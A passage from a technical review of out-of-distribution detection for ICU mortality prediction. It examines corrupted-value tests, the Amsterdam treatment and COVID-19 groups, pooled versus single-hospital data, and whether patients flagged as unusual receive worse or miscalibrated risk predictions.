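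The AE still misses many errors at a factor of 10, where its FPR95 is 47% in eICU. An extra 20 is hard to detect in a total over nearly 600 columns, as with the blood pressure of 150/45. A simple range check on each column would flag a glucose value five standard deviations from the mean.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use this result to argue that overlap can't be the whole reason for poor near-OOD detection, since multiplying a value guarantees a clear difference. Their argument is fair for differences confined to one column, such as height in the eICU test of sex. But a range check wouldn't improve detection in that test, because a man's height is usually within the range of women's heights.

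Multiplication also doesn't always change a value, since zero times 1,000 is still zero. Columns that are zero for nearly everyone may explain why the AE's AUROC levels off near 90% in eICU, and why its FPR95 is still 22.0% at a factor of 1,000. If the AE detected the alteration perfectly in 80% of the columns and did no better than chance in the other 20%, its average AUROC would be 90% and its average FPR95 would be 19%, close to the reported figures. So the AE may be nearly perfect at detecting errors of this size when the multiplication changes the value.

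Penalizing unusually large internal features can fix confidence scores for this test. In their paper on extreme activations, Azizmalayeri and colleagues added their penalty for such features to MSP on a ResNet trained on eICU, and the AUROC at a factor of 1,000 rose from 13.2% to 93.6%. Energy and ReAct, which started from 13.2% and 76.1%, also reached 93.6%, so the penalty evidently determined nearly all of the final result. On the transformer, it raised MSP only from 71.7% to 73.5%.

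They also tried LogitNorm, a training method that keeps the overall size of the logits constant so the network can't become more confident just by enlarging them. It brought MSP on the plain network to 64.6% at a factor of 1,000, and adding the penalty raised that to 89.9%.

Ulmer and colleagues multiplied values by up to 10,000 and found that most confidence and disagreement scores got steadily worse. The anchored ensemble was one exception. They suspect pulling its members towards different random weights made them disagree about extreme records, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble are often confident in the same wrong answer.

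### Treatment and new disease in Amsterdam

Corrupted values are errors in a record, whereas Zadorozhny and colleagues wanted groups that a doctor would recognise. Their prediction model estimates whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, so it is meant for patients who are nearly ready to leave. They suggest three sources of OOD patients:

- people outside fixed criteria, such as an age range
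- people outside criteria that can change during a stay, such as being on a ventilator
- people with a disease that is new or rare in the training data

A single trained detector can score any group that the study's entry rules already exclude. To test other groups, researchers must withhold each one and train a new detector, as in the demographic experiments. Testing the already excluded groups avoids this retraining, but those patients were excluded for medical reasons.

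The main table has 56 columns, mostly averages over the last 24 hours.

| OOD group | Size | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Four to five days before discharge | – | Flow nearly perfect |
| On a ventilator | 15,374 | Flow separates the group best |
| On haemofiltration (a machine filters the blood) | 1,610 | Flow separates the group best |
| Given norepinephrine (raises blood pressure) | 774 | Flow up to 97–98% |
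| Given enoximone (strengthens the heartbeat) | 57 | Flow up to 97–98% |
| Confirmed COVID-19 | 130 | Flow above 90%; AE, VAE and PPCA above 70% |
| Suspected COVID-19 | 140 | Flow above 90% |

The paper gives the size of the ventilated group in patients, but the figure is probably patient-days, since the whole database has 15,753 patients and 58,142 patient-days. Several days from one patient aren't independent, so the group provides less evidence than the count suggests. Sampling error is not a serious concern for the drug and COVID-19 groups. Even with 57 patients, the score of a detector with no information would have a standard error of about four percentage points, and 97% is many standard errors above chance.

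The days before discharge make a particularly good test because the same people supply both ID and OOD records, in the same hospital and with the same staff, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a database. All the detectors except DUE gave higher AUROCs the further patients were from discharge. One column records the time since admission, which could have helped the detectors a little, and patients with many days left are by definition those with long stays. But a patient's condition also changes during recovery, and the detectors probably responded to that change.

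Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that no column directly records whether a patient is on ventilation or haemofiltration, but some come close. For ventilation, the table includes oxygen concentration, a sedation score and tidal volume, the amount of air per breath, which staff usually read off the ventilator. For haemofiltration, it includes urine output, creatinine and urea, which help doctors decide whether the kidneys are failing. A flag for whether anyone measured cardiac output could similarly indicate which patients were on heart drugs. These were strong clues, although the detectors still had to combine them.

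The COVID-19 result is harder to interpret. The patients came from the same intensive-care unit, but their records came through a separate national database set up during the pandemic. The public version of the main dataset ends in 2016, so changes in equipment, treatment or data processing could have contributed to the flow's score. The score also exceeded 90% for patients who were only suspected of having COVID-19. These patients may have had similar lung problems, or the score may reflect something that all records from 2020 shared. A comparison group of patients without COVID-19 from the same months would help distinguish these explanations.

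### Which measurements drive a warning

One way to investigate is to ask which columns raised a patient's novelty score. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a score among the columns. Let v(S) be the expected novelty score when only the columns in a set S are known. Column j then receives

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

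where the sum runs over every set S of the other d − 1 columns. In words, SHAP reveals the columns one at a time, notes how much the score changes when it reveals column j, and averages over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

The patient with a blood pressure of 150/45 has a squared distance of 22.5 in PPCA, compared with an average of 2 for training patients. The two readings play symmetrical roles, so SHAP gives each of them half of the extra 20.5. A doctor would see a systolic pressure of 150 and a diastolic pressure of 45 listed as equal contributors, although each is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the combination is the problem. With dozens of columns for the same variable, the contribution could also spread so thinly that no column stands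 out. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with correlated features.

They propose two checks. In the first, researchers split the patients by one column, such as heart rate, and train the detector on one group. If the detector flags patients in the other group for the right reason, SHAP should attribute much of their novelty score to heart rate. In the second, doctors look at the test patients with the highest novelty scores and judge whether the columns that SHAP ranks highest make medical sense.

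An exact calculation with 56 columns would require evaluating more than 10¹⁶ sets of columns, so the software estimates the contributions. Estimating them took an average of 24 seconds per patient for the flow and 34 for the VAE, the two detectors that Zadorozhny and colleagues considered most consistent. They report no rankings of columns for the ventilated or COVID-19 patients. A ranking would have shown whether tidal volume produced the ventilation result. The same analysis on MIMIC-IV and eICU could show whether the detectors were mainly responding to the number of measurements.

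### How near the Amsterdam groups are

Zadorozhny and colleagues call their groups near-OOD, which fits the usual convention because most come from the same hospital as the training patients. But an AUROC of 97% means that the norepinephrine group overlaps with the training patients by at most about 25%. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, and a training population selected for being close to discharge should contain few such patients. Men and women on the same ward also differ, for example in height, but neither group is defined by a condition like shock.

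The direction of the test also makes detection easier. As with the cardiovascular-unit split, the OOD patients are sicker and probably more varied than the training patients, so a detector can score well without learning anything specific about ventilators or drugs. The Amsterdam results therefore make it more believable that a detector can pick up some differences between routes of admission, at least when one route brings in sicker patients. They give little reason to expect that it can pick up differences in sex or ethnicity.

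Zadorozhny and colleagues list age and race as examples of fixed criteria, but report no Amsterdam results for a demographic group. Their table would suit such a test well. Researchers could remove the sex columns, train the flow only on women close to discharge and score men at the same stage. Both groups would then be in a similar condition, and the hospital, columns and processing would match those in the treatment tests.

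Without that experiment, it is risky to choose a detector for hard cases based on the easy tests. A hospital that relied on the Amsterdam results, or on the test with eICU as ID, would pick the flow, which had the lowest average AUROC on the near-OOD splits.

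## Whether mixed source populations explain the failures

The training data may limit detection more than the choice of detector does. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest this for eICU, which pools patients from 208 hospitals. They argue that no detector does much better than chance on eICU because its in-distribution patients are so diverse and the out-of-distribution patients are so similar to them. MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital, and they consider it less diverse, which would explain why some detectors did better on it.

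They also use diversity to explain why networks trained on eICU were less overconfident about patients from the other database, but they acknowledge that diversity didn't prevent overconfidence about corrupted values.

### The two splits that both databases share

The benchmark tested only sex and age in both databases. On age, all seven density-based detectors scored higher in MIMIC-IV, by an average of 5.9 points, as the explanation predicts. On sex, six of the seven scored slightly lower in MIMIC-IV, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only the eICU table included height and weight.

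The benchmark's best results came from the cardiovascular unit and same-day surgery, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested only in MIMIC-IV. Those splits may be easier. eICU also covers many types of unit, according to *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient*, so researchers could run a similar test there. The closest comparison is by Ulmer and colleagues, who withheld elective admissions from both MIMIC-III and eICU. Detection failed in both, even though MIMIC-III comes from a single hospital.

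The databases also differ in ways unrelated to the number of hospitals. The eICU cohort is three times as large, its death rate is about half that of MIMIC-IV, and the two tables have different variables and missing values. If columns were independent, the squared distance of an ID patient would have a standard deviation of 34 with eICU's 588 monitored columns and 27 with MIMIC-IV's 378, so the same difference between groups would be harder to detect in eICU. An AUROC of 56.8%, which the autoencoder (AE) reached on age in MIMIC-IV, would drop to about 55.4%. The number of columns would therefore explain a small part of the fall to 50.0%, even without any difference in diversity.

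### Sex and age within one hospital

In *BEDS-Bench*, Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) used only MIMIC-III patients for their sex and age tests. They used the benchmark's other database, from a Chinese children's hospital, in comparisons between adults, children and newborns. They trained seven kinds of mortality model on the first 24 hours of data and used the entropy of the prediction as the novelty score. Within each set of comparisons, they cut every training group to the size of the smallest, which removes the problem of unequal group sizes that affected the earlier withheld-group experiments.

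For sex, the novelty scores of all seven models had AUROCs between 49.2% and 51.0%. Mixing hospitals can't be the reason, because there was only one. The results for two of the models show how different age was:

| Training group | OOD group | Logistic regression: predicting death in OOD group | Logistic regression: detecting OOD group | Random forest: predicting death in OOD group | Random forest: detecting OOD group |
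|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 78.1% | 49.6% | 82.3% | 49.2% |
| Women | Men | 76.2% | 50.0% | 80.4% | 50.5% |
| Age 15–50 | Age 50–60 | 75.7% | 54.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| Age 15–50 | Age 60–70 | 71.1% | 56.3% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Age 15–50 | Age 70–80 | 66.1% | 60.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Age 15–50 | Over 80 | 61.1% | 71.3% | 62.3% | 77.8% |

The age results look much better than the 57% in MIMIC-IV, but Avati and colleagues left age among the inputs. Including age may also explain why the random forest's scores barely change across age bands. A decision tree trained on people up to 50 can't split on any higher age, so it treats an 85-year-old's age like a 55-year-old's. With logistic regression, predicted risk can keep rising with age, and entropy rises with it.

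Avati and colleagues dispute that chance-level detection of sex is a failure. Their models predicted death about equally well for both sexes, whichever sex they were trained on, and the predicted probabilities were about equally accurate too. They argue that a model therefore need not be less confident about the other sex. This is a good argument against warning doctors about every man when a model was trained on women. But it relies on outcomes from both sexes, so a hospital with data only on women couldn't have checked beforehand that the model worked as well for men.

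### How much variation pooling would have to add

Suppose that within each hospital, men average 0.5 standard deviations higher than women on some measurement. Pooling hospitals leaves that difference unchanged but adds the variation between hospitals, so the difference shrinks relative to the overall spread. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between hospitals. With an ICC of ρ, the standardised difference after pooling is 0.5 × √(1 − ρ).

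| ICC | Standardised difference | AUROC of the best score | AUROC of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 63.1% | 53.4% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 59.9% | 51.9% |

*Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan* treats an ICC above 10% as substantial variation between hospitals, but an ICC of 10% makes almost no difference here. In this example, the squared distance loses its advantage over chance roughly in proportion to the ICC, so lowering the AE's 56.8% on age to 50.0% would require an ICC close to 100%.

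Treatment is more likely than physiology to vary that much. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* measured how consistently hospitals followed 26 recommendations. The ICC exceeded 10% for 22 of them and was about 51% for the use of vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. As *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* explains, the median odds ratio compares otherwise identical patients in two randomly chosen units, always dividing the higher odds by the lower. By the usual conversion, an ICC of 10% corresponds to a median odds ratio of 1.8, and an ICC of 51% to 5.8. Blood pressure and heart rate probably vary less between hospitals than such treatment decisions do, although the decisions affect both.

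Modest variation between hospitals could weaken detection more if it falls in a direction where patients vary little. In the earlier blood pressure example, systolic and diastolic pressure usually rise together, and the variance in the direction where they move apart is only 0.2. Suppose hospitals differ in that direction, perhaps because they measure pressure differently, and this adds another 0.2. Each pressure then has an ICC of only 9%, but the ICC in that direction is 50%. A detector that relies on unusual combinations could lose much of its signal even though each variable on its own looks similar across hospitals.

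### How different the hospitals are

eICU may not be more varied in every measurement. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) compared MIMIC-III with the regions of eICU and found that blood pH and inspired oxygen had a wider range in MIMIC-III. Staff at the MIMIC-III hospital also recorded inspired oxygen two to four times as often. A single large teaching hospital can have a wide variety of patients, since it treats heart surgery, trauma and sepsis patients in separate units.

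The eICU hospitals do differ from each other, though. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) compared 14 features, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, in 1,631 stays from each of the ten largest hospitals, and found that every pair of hospitals differed significantly. As with the Welch test, significance doesn't show how large the differences are, and the test doesn't give an ICC.

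When Singh and colleagues moved mortality prediction models from one hospital to another, AUROC fell by a median of 1.8 points, but the median fall was 8.7 points for models from the largest hospital. The size of the shift between two hospitals correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy.

Other transfers don't isolate the effect of mixing hospitals either. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained a model on MIMIC-IV that predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 89.7%. The AUROC fell to 83.3% in Bern, 77.4% at Stanford and 72.7% in eICU. eICU, the mixed database, gave the worst result, but the two single hospitals also differ by about six points.

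Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care*, treated 127 eICU hospitals as separate environments and left out one at a time. They matched training sizes by sampling patients within each hospital, so a model trained on more hospitals didn't also get more patients. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data brought no significant improvement. The hospitals may have been similar enough for a model to do without those data, or the method may have labelled the wrong hospitals as OOD.

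The second possibility is serious because most hospitals contributed few patients. The study had 29,082 patients from 127 hospitals, or about 229 per hospital. At eICU's overall death rate of 9%, about 20 patients per hospital would have died. If a model had a true AUROC of 85% everywhere, its measured AUROC at a hospital of that size would have a standard error of more than five points. The lowest of the 127 measured AUROCs would then be around 70% by chance alone, and the model would appear to fail at that hospital.

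### Ethnicity and the choice of hospital

Hospitals also matter when researchers split patients by ethnicity, because ethnic groups are spread unevenly among hospitals. In one of the ten hospitals that Singh and colleagues studied, African American, Hispanic and Asian patients together made up only 3.2% of stays. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) used two eICU hospitals, one with more African American and younger patients and the other with more Caucasian patients.

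A detector can pick up such a difference from measurement counts, even without the hospital's name, because some hospitals measure more often than others. A detector trained on Caucasian patients could therefore flag an African American patient because his hospital measures more or less often than those in the training data, and it might give a Caucasian patient at the same hospital the same score.

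The health system where patients are treated can help predict their race. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* reports that across eight American health systems, the share of Black patients ranges from 7.1% at the University of Minnesota to 66% at the University of Chicago. Based on the published counts, scoring each patient only by the share of Black patients in their health system would separate Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 74%.

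A novelty detector wouldn't necessarily find this signal, because it isn't given the groups' shares in advance. If it learned only how common each health system is among patients who aren't Black, it would detect Black patients with an AUROC of 51%. Emory University, for instance, treats many Black patients but also many others, so the detector wouldn't score its patients as novel. If it were trained on Black patients instead, it would detect the other patients with an AUROC of 69%, because Black patients are concentrated in fewer systems.

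In the benchmark, the asymmetry is reversed, with the AE, PPCA and the flow doing better when Caucasian patients were ID. Place of treatment therefore probably doesn't fully explain the flow's 61.1%, although eICU's hospitals may have a different mix from these eight systems. Researchers could check directly by counting how often an OOD patient scores higher than an ID patient from the same hospital, then combining the results across hospitals. If the 61.1% fell to 50%, the detector had been distinguishing between hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't report this comparison.

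### One hospital against ten

None of these studies varies the number of hospitals while keeping everything else the same. eICU has enough data to do it, and the study by Singh and colleagues provides most of the design. About 750 of the 1,631 stays at each of their ten hospitals would be women's. Researchers could set aside 250 women and all the men for testing and proceed as follows:

1. Train a detector on 500 women from one hospital, test it on that hospital's patients, and repeat this for all ten.
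2. Train a detector on 50 women from each of the ten hospitals, so that the total is again 500, and test it on the same patients.
3. Repeat the second step after subtracting each hospital's average from every column.

All three steps would use the same features, data preparation and withheld group. If diversity explains the failures, the AUROC should be higher in the first step than in the second, and the third should recover much of the difference. If all three stay near 50%, diversity does not explain the failures for sex. The standard error of the average over ten hospitals would be about 0.7 points, so a gap like the six points on age would be obvious.

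Researchers should score both kinds of detector on pairs of patients from the same hospital, because otherwise the second step would also measure differences between hospitals. With only 500 training patients, the detectors would need a small set of features, such as the 14 that Singh and colleagues used. Researchers should also train an ordinary classifier on labelled men and women at each step, to see how much pooling hides the difference between the sexes. Repeating the experiment with patients over 70 would test the one shared split where the explanation currently looks right.

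Size matching of this kind is already practical. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) matched training-set sizes when transferring mortality models between MIMIC and eICU, to check whether sample size alone explained the results.

### A detector for each hospital

If pooling does hide unfamiliar patients, each hospital could train its own detector. The main drawback is that each detector would have less data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) found 82 eICU hospitals with at least 500 records, for a total of 106,488 records, or about 1,300 per hospital. A hospital with 500 records and 588 columns can't fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, because it has fewer records than columns. PPCA would still work, but it would learn the correlations from very little data.

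Subtracting each hospital's averages from the pooled data requires far fewer patients than training a separate detector for each hospital. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 10%, a hospital's average typically differs from the overall average by a third of the standard deviation within a hospital. Fifty patients are enough to estimate a hospital's average with a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, less than half that difference. A shared detector can then learn the correlations between measurements from all hospitals' patients. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove differences between hospitals in how measurements relate to each other.

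A local detector may also react to how the data are represented. *SMI* (2026) trained density models on single eICU hospitals and measured how much the log-likelihood changed for patients from another hospital. The gap was 74.06 when the language model BioBERT encoded the medical concepts and 50.77 when the codes came from a medical ontology (a structured catalogue of concepts). The hospitals were the same, so about a third of the apparent gap depended on the encoding.

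A hospital would usually still want pooled data for the mortality model itself, because the same variety that widens the range of patients a detector treats as normal can improve the model's predictions. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) splits the prediction error in a new hospital into three parts: error in the estimated effects of the predictors, variation between hospitals, and variation between patients. Only the first part depends on the training data. In a simulation with 200 patients, spreading them over 40 hospitals instead of five reduced the total error from 5.90 to 5.21. The simulation fixed the other two parts at a total of 5, so the avoidable error fell from about 0.9 to 0.2.

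A hospital could combine a pooled mortality model with a local detector, but the detector would flag patients who are unusual for that hospital, including some who are well represented in the mortality model's training data. A small hospital that rarely treats kidney failure would get warnings about its kidney-failure patients even if the model had been trained on thousands of similar patients.

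## Whether unusual patients get worse predictions

A warning about a kidney-failure patient helps a doctor only if the mortality model is likely to be wrong about that patient. The detection AUROCs discussed so far measure how well a detector recognises members of a group, not how well the mortality model predicts their outcomes. A model can predict well for a kind of patient missing from its training data and badly for one that appears there thousands of times.

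### Mortality prediction for withheld groups

Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted death in each withheld group. The table gives the AUROC of the recalibrated neural network, which scored 84.7% on ordinary test patients in MIMIC-III and 84.4% in eICU.

| Withheld group | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85% | 83% |
| White patients | 83% | 81% |
| Black patients | 85% | 84% |
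| Elective admissions | 88% | 79% |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 74% | 82% |
| Acute renal failure | 78% | 79% |
| Hypertension with complications | 81% | 91% |
| Thyroid disorders | 81% | 85% |
| Newborns | 34% | – |

For women, the anchored ensemble scored 82% in MIMIC-III and 81% in eICU, within about two points of its overall results. So models trained without women or without Black patients still ranked those patients by risk about as well as they ranked others. A perfect detector would have flagged all of them, but doctors could have learned little from the warnings about where the ranking failed.

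Emergency patients in MIMIC-III are the exception among adults. Seven of the eight models scored between 71% and 75% on them (the eighth, the Bayesian network, was poor on most groups). Scores didn't fall in the same way in eICU, where few emergency admissions were labelled and withholding them left the training data almost intact. A shortage of deaths in the training data therefore probably caused much of the fall in MIMIC-III.

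The models failed on newborns, the only group that the detectors recognised as unusual. The network's AUROC for newborns was 34%, which means it usually gave those who survived a higher risk of death than those who died, so a warning would have been justified.

AUROC can also be lower within a group even when the model's predictions are no worse. Suppose a model knows every patient's true risk, the log-odds of death follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and deaths are rare. The log-odds for patients who die then follow nearly the same curve, shifted up by s², so the AUROC is about Φ(s/√2). That is 86% when s is 1.5 and 76% when s is 1. Patients with acute renal failure already share a serious illness, so their risks may vary less than in a mixed population, which could explain part of the lower AUROC in that group. A fairer test would compare the model with a second one trained on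 patients like those in the test.

### A hospital without cardiac surgery

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, using data from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals: Amsterdam UMC, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam. Their models predict whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and trained one model per hospital plus a fourth on pooled data from OLVG and Maasstad. The inputs were 52 features available at all three hospitals and excluded measurement counts, which removes one way of telling the hospitals apart.

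Maasstad doesn't perform cardiac surgery, so its model was trained without any cardiac surgery patients. They made up 60% of the test patients at OLVG and 47% at Amsterdam UMC. This resembles the admission splits in MIMIC-IV, except that nobody had to remove patients to create the gap. The table compares each hospital's own model with the models from the other two hospitals.

| Test patients | Hospital's own model | Maasstad model | Model from the other hospital with cardiac surgery |
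|---|---|---|---|
| OLVG, cardiac surgery | 71.6% | 64.1% | 65.9% |
| OLVG, all others | 69.5% | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| Amsterdam UMC, cardiac surgery | 77.3% | 70.9% | 75.6% |
| Amsterdam UMC, all others | 68.1% | 66.9% | 66.1% |

Maasstad did not perform cardiac surgery, so its model had no cardiac surgery patients in its training data. At OLVG, the model fell 7.5 points behind the local model on these patients, but only about one point behind on the rest. The Amsterdam UMC model, which had trained on thousands of cardiac surgery patients, still fell 5.7 points behind on the same OLVG patients, so most of the Maasstad model's loss would probably have occurred even if Maasstad had performed cardiac surgery.

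At Amsterdam UMC, training on cardiac surgery patients seems to have mattered more, because the OLVG model beat the Maasstad model by 4.7 points. Neither difference is estimated precisely. The Maasstad model's AUROC on these patients had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across the five splits of the data.

Dam and colleagues point out that OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery and has strict local protocols for when cardiac surgery patients enter and leave intensive care. The same admission label can therefore cover rather different patients and practices. A detector that only recognised cardiac surgery wouldn't have shown that the Amsterdam UMC model was also unreliable at OLVG.

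### Good ranking with the wrong risks

If a model doubled every predicted risk, its AUROC wouldn't change. To decide whether a patient can safely leave intensive care, a doctor also needs calibrated risks, meaning that among patients given a risk of 5%, about 5% later die or return to intensive care. Dam and colleagues left their models uncalibrated to see how far off the predicted risks would be.

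| Test patients | Died or returned | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | Amsterdam UMC model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLVG, cardiac surgery | 4.3% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| OLVG, all others | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Amsterdam UMC, cardiac surgery | 2.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Amsterdam UMC, all others | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 8.1% |

The OLVG model ranked Amsterdam UMC's cardiac surgery patients by risk almost as well as the local model did, but its average predicted risk was nearly four times the true rate. A doctor who trusted those predictions might keep patients in intensive care unnecessarily.

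This miscalibration also made the model worse at ranking patients across the whole hospital. When Dam and colleagues tested the OLVG model at Amsterdam UMC, it lost only about two points within each group but six points on all patients together. The other patients actually had four times the risk of cardiac surgery patients, but the model predicted 11.3% for them and 8.5% for cardiac surgery patients, so it often ranked a cardiac surgery patient above someone at greater risk.

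The Maasstad model's training data included no cardiac surgery patients. At OLVG, it ranked these patients poorly by risk, but its average prediction for them was close to the actual rate. It ranked the other patients nearly as well as the local model did, but predicted an average risk of 6.7% when 10.8% died or returned. A detector that flagged only the cardiac surgery patients would have given no warning about the others, whose risk the model underestimated.

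The pooled model did only slightly better on Amsterdam UMC patients than the two single-hospital models (71.1%, against 70.5% and 69.7%), while a model trained on local data scored 76.5%. Dam and colleagues conclude that performance was "comparable" across hospitals, especially without cardiac surgery patients, and that a hospital must calibrate the model before using it. They have a commercial interest in the first conclusion, because the company Pacmed sells the model, Dam worked there part-time, and Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties. This interest probably didn't shape the calibration results, which are unflattering, but "comparable" is a much better description of how the models ranked patients than of the risks they predicted.

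### Accuracy at different novelty scores

Dam and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on each hospital's data as a novelty detector. On OLVG patients, scores from the Maasstad and OLVG autoencoders had a correlation of only 0.48, which rose to 0.87 when cardiac surgery patients were excluded. The scores therefore differed mainly for cardiac surgery patients, as expected if the Maasstad autoencoder scored them as novel.

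The study then grouped patients by the novelty score of the autoencoder trained on the pooled data. The models from OLVG and Maasstad and the pooled model performed about equally well across most of the range of scores. Only the Amsterdam UMC model, which performed better than the others at low scores, got worse as the score rose. That is odd, because the score measures how much a patient differs from those at the other two hospitals, which shouldn't matter to a model trained at Amsterdam UMC. The score may partly reflect how hard patients are to rank. When cardiac surgery patients were excluded, all the models performed about equally well.

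Every model performed worse on patients above the 99th percentile of novelty scores. But one percent of an Amsterdam UMC test set is about 30 patients, and at the hospital's average rate about two of them would die or be readmitted, so the AUROC for this group is very uncertain. Even if the decline is real, a threshold at that level would flag only 1% of patients.

Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found a similar pattern with far more data in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. They trained a network to tell normal from abnormal brain recordings, or electroencephalograms (EEGs). They then tested withholding predictions when a novelty score was high, when the network's confidence was low, or when either was true. To create out-of-distribution (OOD) data, they resampled recordings to 200 measurements a second, although the network expected 100.

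| Predictions withheld for | Accuracy, ordinary recordings | Share predicted | Accuracy, half of recordings altered | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% | 100.0% |
| High novelty | 80.8% | 98.5% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Low confidence | 83.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Either | 84.1% | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

The novelty score detected the altered recordings, whereas the model's confidence hardly helped. Among ordinary recordings, low confidence marked many of the wrong predictions, while the novelty score was little help in finding them except in the top 1% of scores. The altered recordings resemble data entered in the wrong units more than data from a near-OOD patient. For a near-OOD patient, such as a man whose record looks much like the women's records that a model trained on, the results for ordinary recordings are probably the better guide, so the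 model's confidence may be more useful to a doctor than a novelty score.

### Unusual patients are often the sickest

Novelty scores can also be hard to interpret because they rise with severity. *STREAM* (Namvar, Ram and colleagues, 2026) describes intensive-care patients by 26 routine measurements. It compares the patient population at successive times and divides the typical course of a stay into five "states". At each time, it assigns a patient to the nearest state by Mahalanobis distance and checks whether the patient lies within a boundary meant to hold 95% of that state. Patients inside the boundary for at most 10% of their stay count as outliers.

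| Database | Stays | Intensive-care deaths, outliers | Intensive-care deaths, patients inside for at least 90% of their stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 158,294 | 37.6% | 2.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | 84,517 | 33.5% | 3.2% |

Death rates differed much less between states, ranging only from 2.0% to 5.5% in eICU. By 72 hours, Mahalanobis distance was the most influential input in a model predicting death. However, Namvar and colleagues classified outliers using the whole stay, including the hours before death, when measurements are often most extreme. The contrast between outliers and other patients would probably be smaller if they had used only the first day.

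The outliers in eICU come from the same population that defined the states, so they are rare in-distribution patients, but a detector built on the same distance would still flag them. If outliers were 5% of eICU stays, for example, they would account for about a third of intensive-care deaths there. A hospital that withheld predictions for outliers would then lose its risk estimates for many of the patients who most needed attention. High mortality doesn't mean that those estimates were wrong, since Meijerink and colleagues found that some extremely sick patients are easy to classify.

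Severity also complicates the most direct evidence that unusual patients get worse predictions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues predicted death within 30 days for 10,693 patients who had an aortic valve implanted through a catheter. They trained a logistic regression on patients from four Dutch hospitals, tested it on patients from a fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been the test hospital. An autoencoder scored how much each patient differed from the training hospitals' patients. In all five tests, prediction error rose with this novelty score and was markedly higher for patients above a cutoff at the 90th percentile. At one hospital, most of the rise occurred among the tenth of patients with the highest scores.

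They measured error with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for patients who died and 0 for survivors. They chose it because a hospital's overall score is a weighted average of its subgroups' scores. But the score also depends on the group's mortality rate. If every patient in a group has the same risk r and the model predicts exactly r, the score is r(1 − r). Even with these perfect predictions, the score would be 0.03 for a group with the mortality of STREAM's typical MIMIC-IV patients and 0.22 for one with the mortality of its outliers.

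So the rising error could mean that the model was unreliable for unusual patients, that these patients died more often, or both. Comparing the average predicted risk with the actual death rate at each level of novelty would help separate these explanations.

Reweighting each test hospital's patients to resemble the training patients shrank or eliminated the performance gap from internal validation at three of the four hospitals that had one. This is consistent with the model working well on familiar patients, although the reweighting could also have changed the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients. The gap remained at the fourth hospital, so the model was probably less reliable there even for patients who resembled the training patients.

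Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis reports that predictions were also worse for out-of-distribution patients when models were used to predict falls and to compare the quality of intensive-care units. A unit's rating typically depends on whether more of its patients die than a model predicts. If the model underestimates the risk of unusual patients, a unit that treats many of them will look worse than it is. A novelty score may be more useful for comparing units than at the bedside, because an analyst can examine flagged patients as a group after their outcomes are known.

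### Checking the model on similar patients

Another approach checks the prediction model directly. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, accept a prediction only if it passes two tests. The first is a simple density test:

reliability(x) = 1 − mₓ/m,

where m is the number of columns and mₓ is the number in which the patient's value lies outside limits found in the training data. The second test, which they call local fit, finds the training patients nearest to the new one and checks how often the model was right about them. A patient from a well-represented group can therefore still fail if the model does badly on that group.

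They tried this on a table derived from MIMIC-III, with a random forest that predicted death in hospital and was trained only on men. The test set had 2,273 women and 893 men.

| Patients in the test set | Survived, as predicted | Died, as predicted | Survived, but model predicted death | Died, but model predicted survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,658 | 31 | 30 | 447 |
| Rated reliable | 1,416 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
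| Rated unreliable | 1,242 | 23 | 30 | 437 |

Every prediction rated reliable was correct, although the published counts contain an error, because ten missed deaths appear in neither of the two lower rows. But the random forest identified only 31 of the 478 deaths. It was right about 2,689 patients, one more than a rule that predicted survival for everyone.

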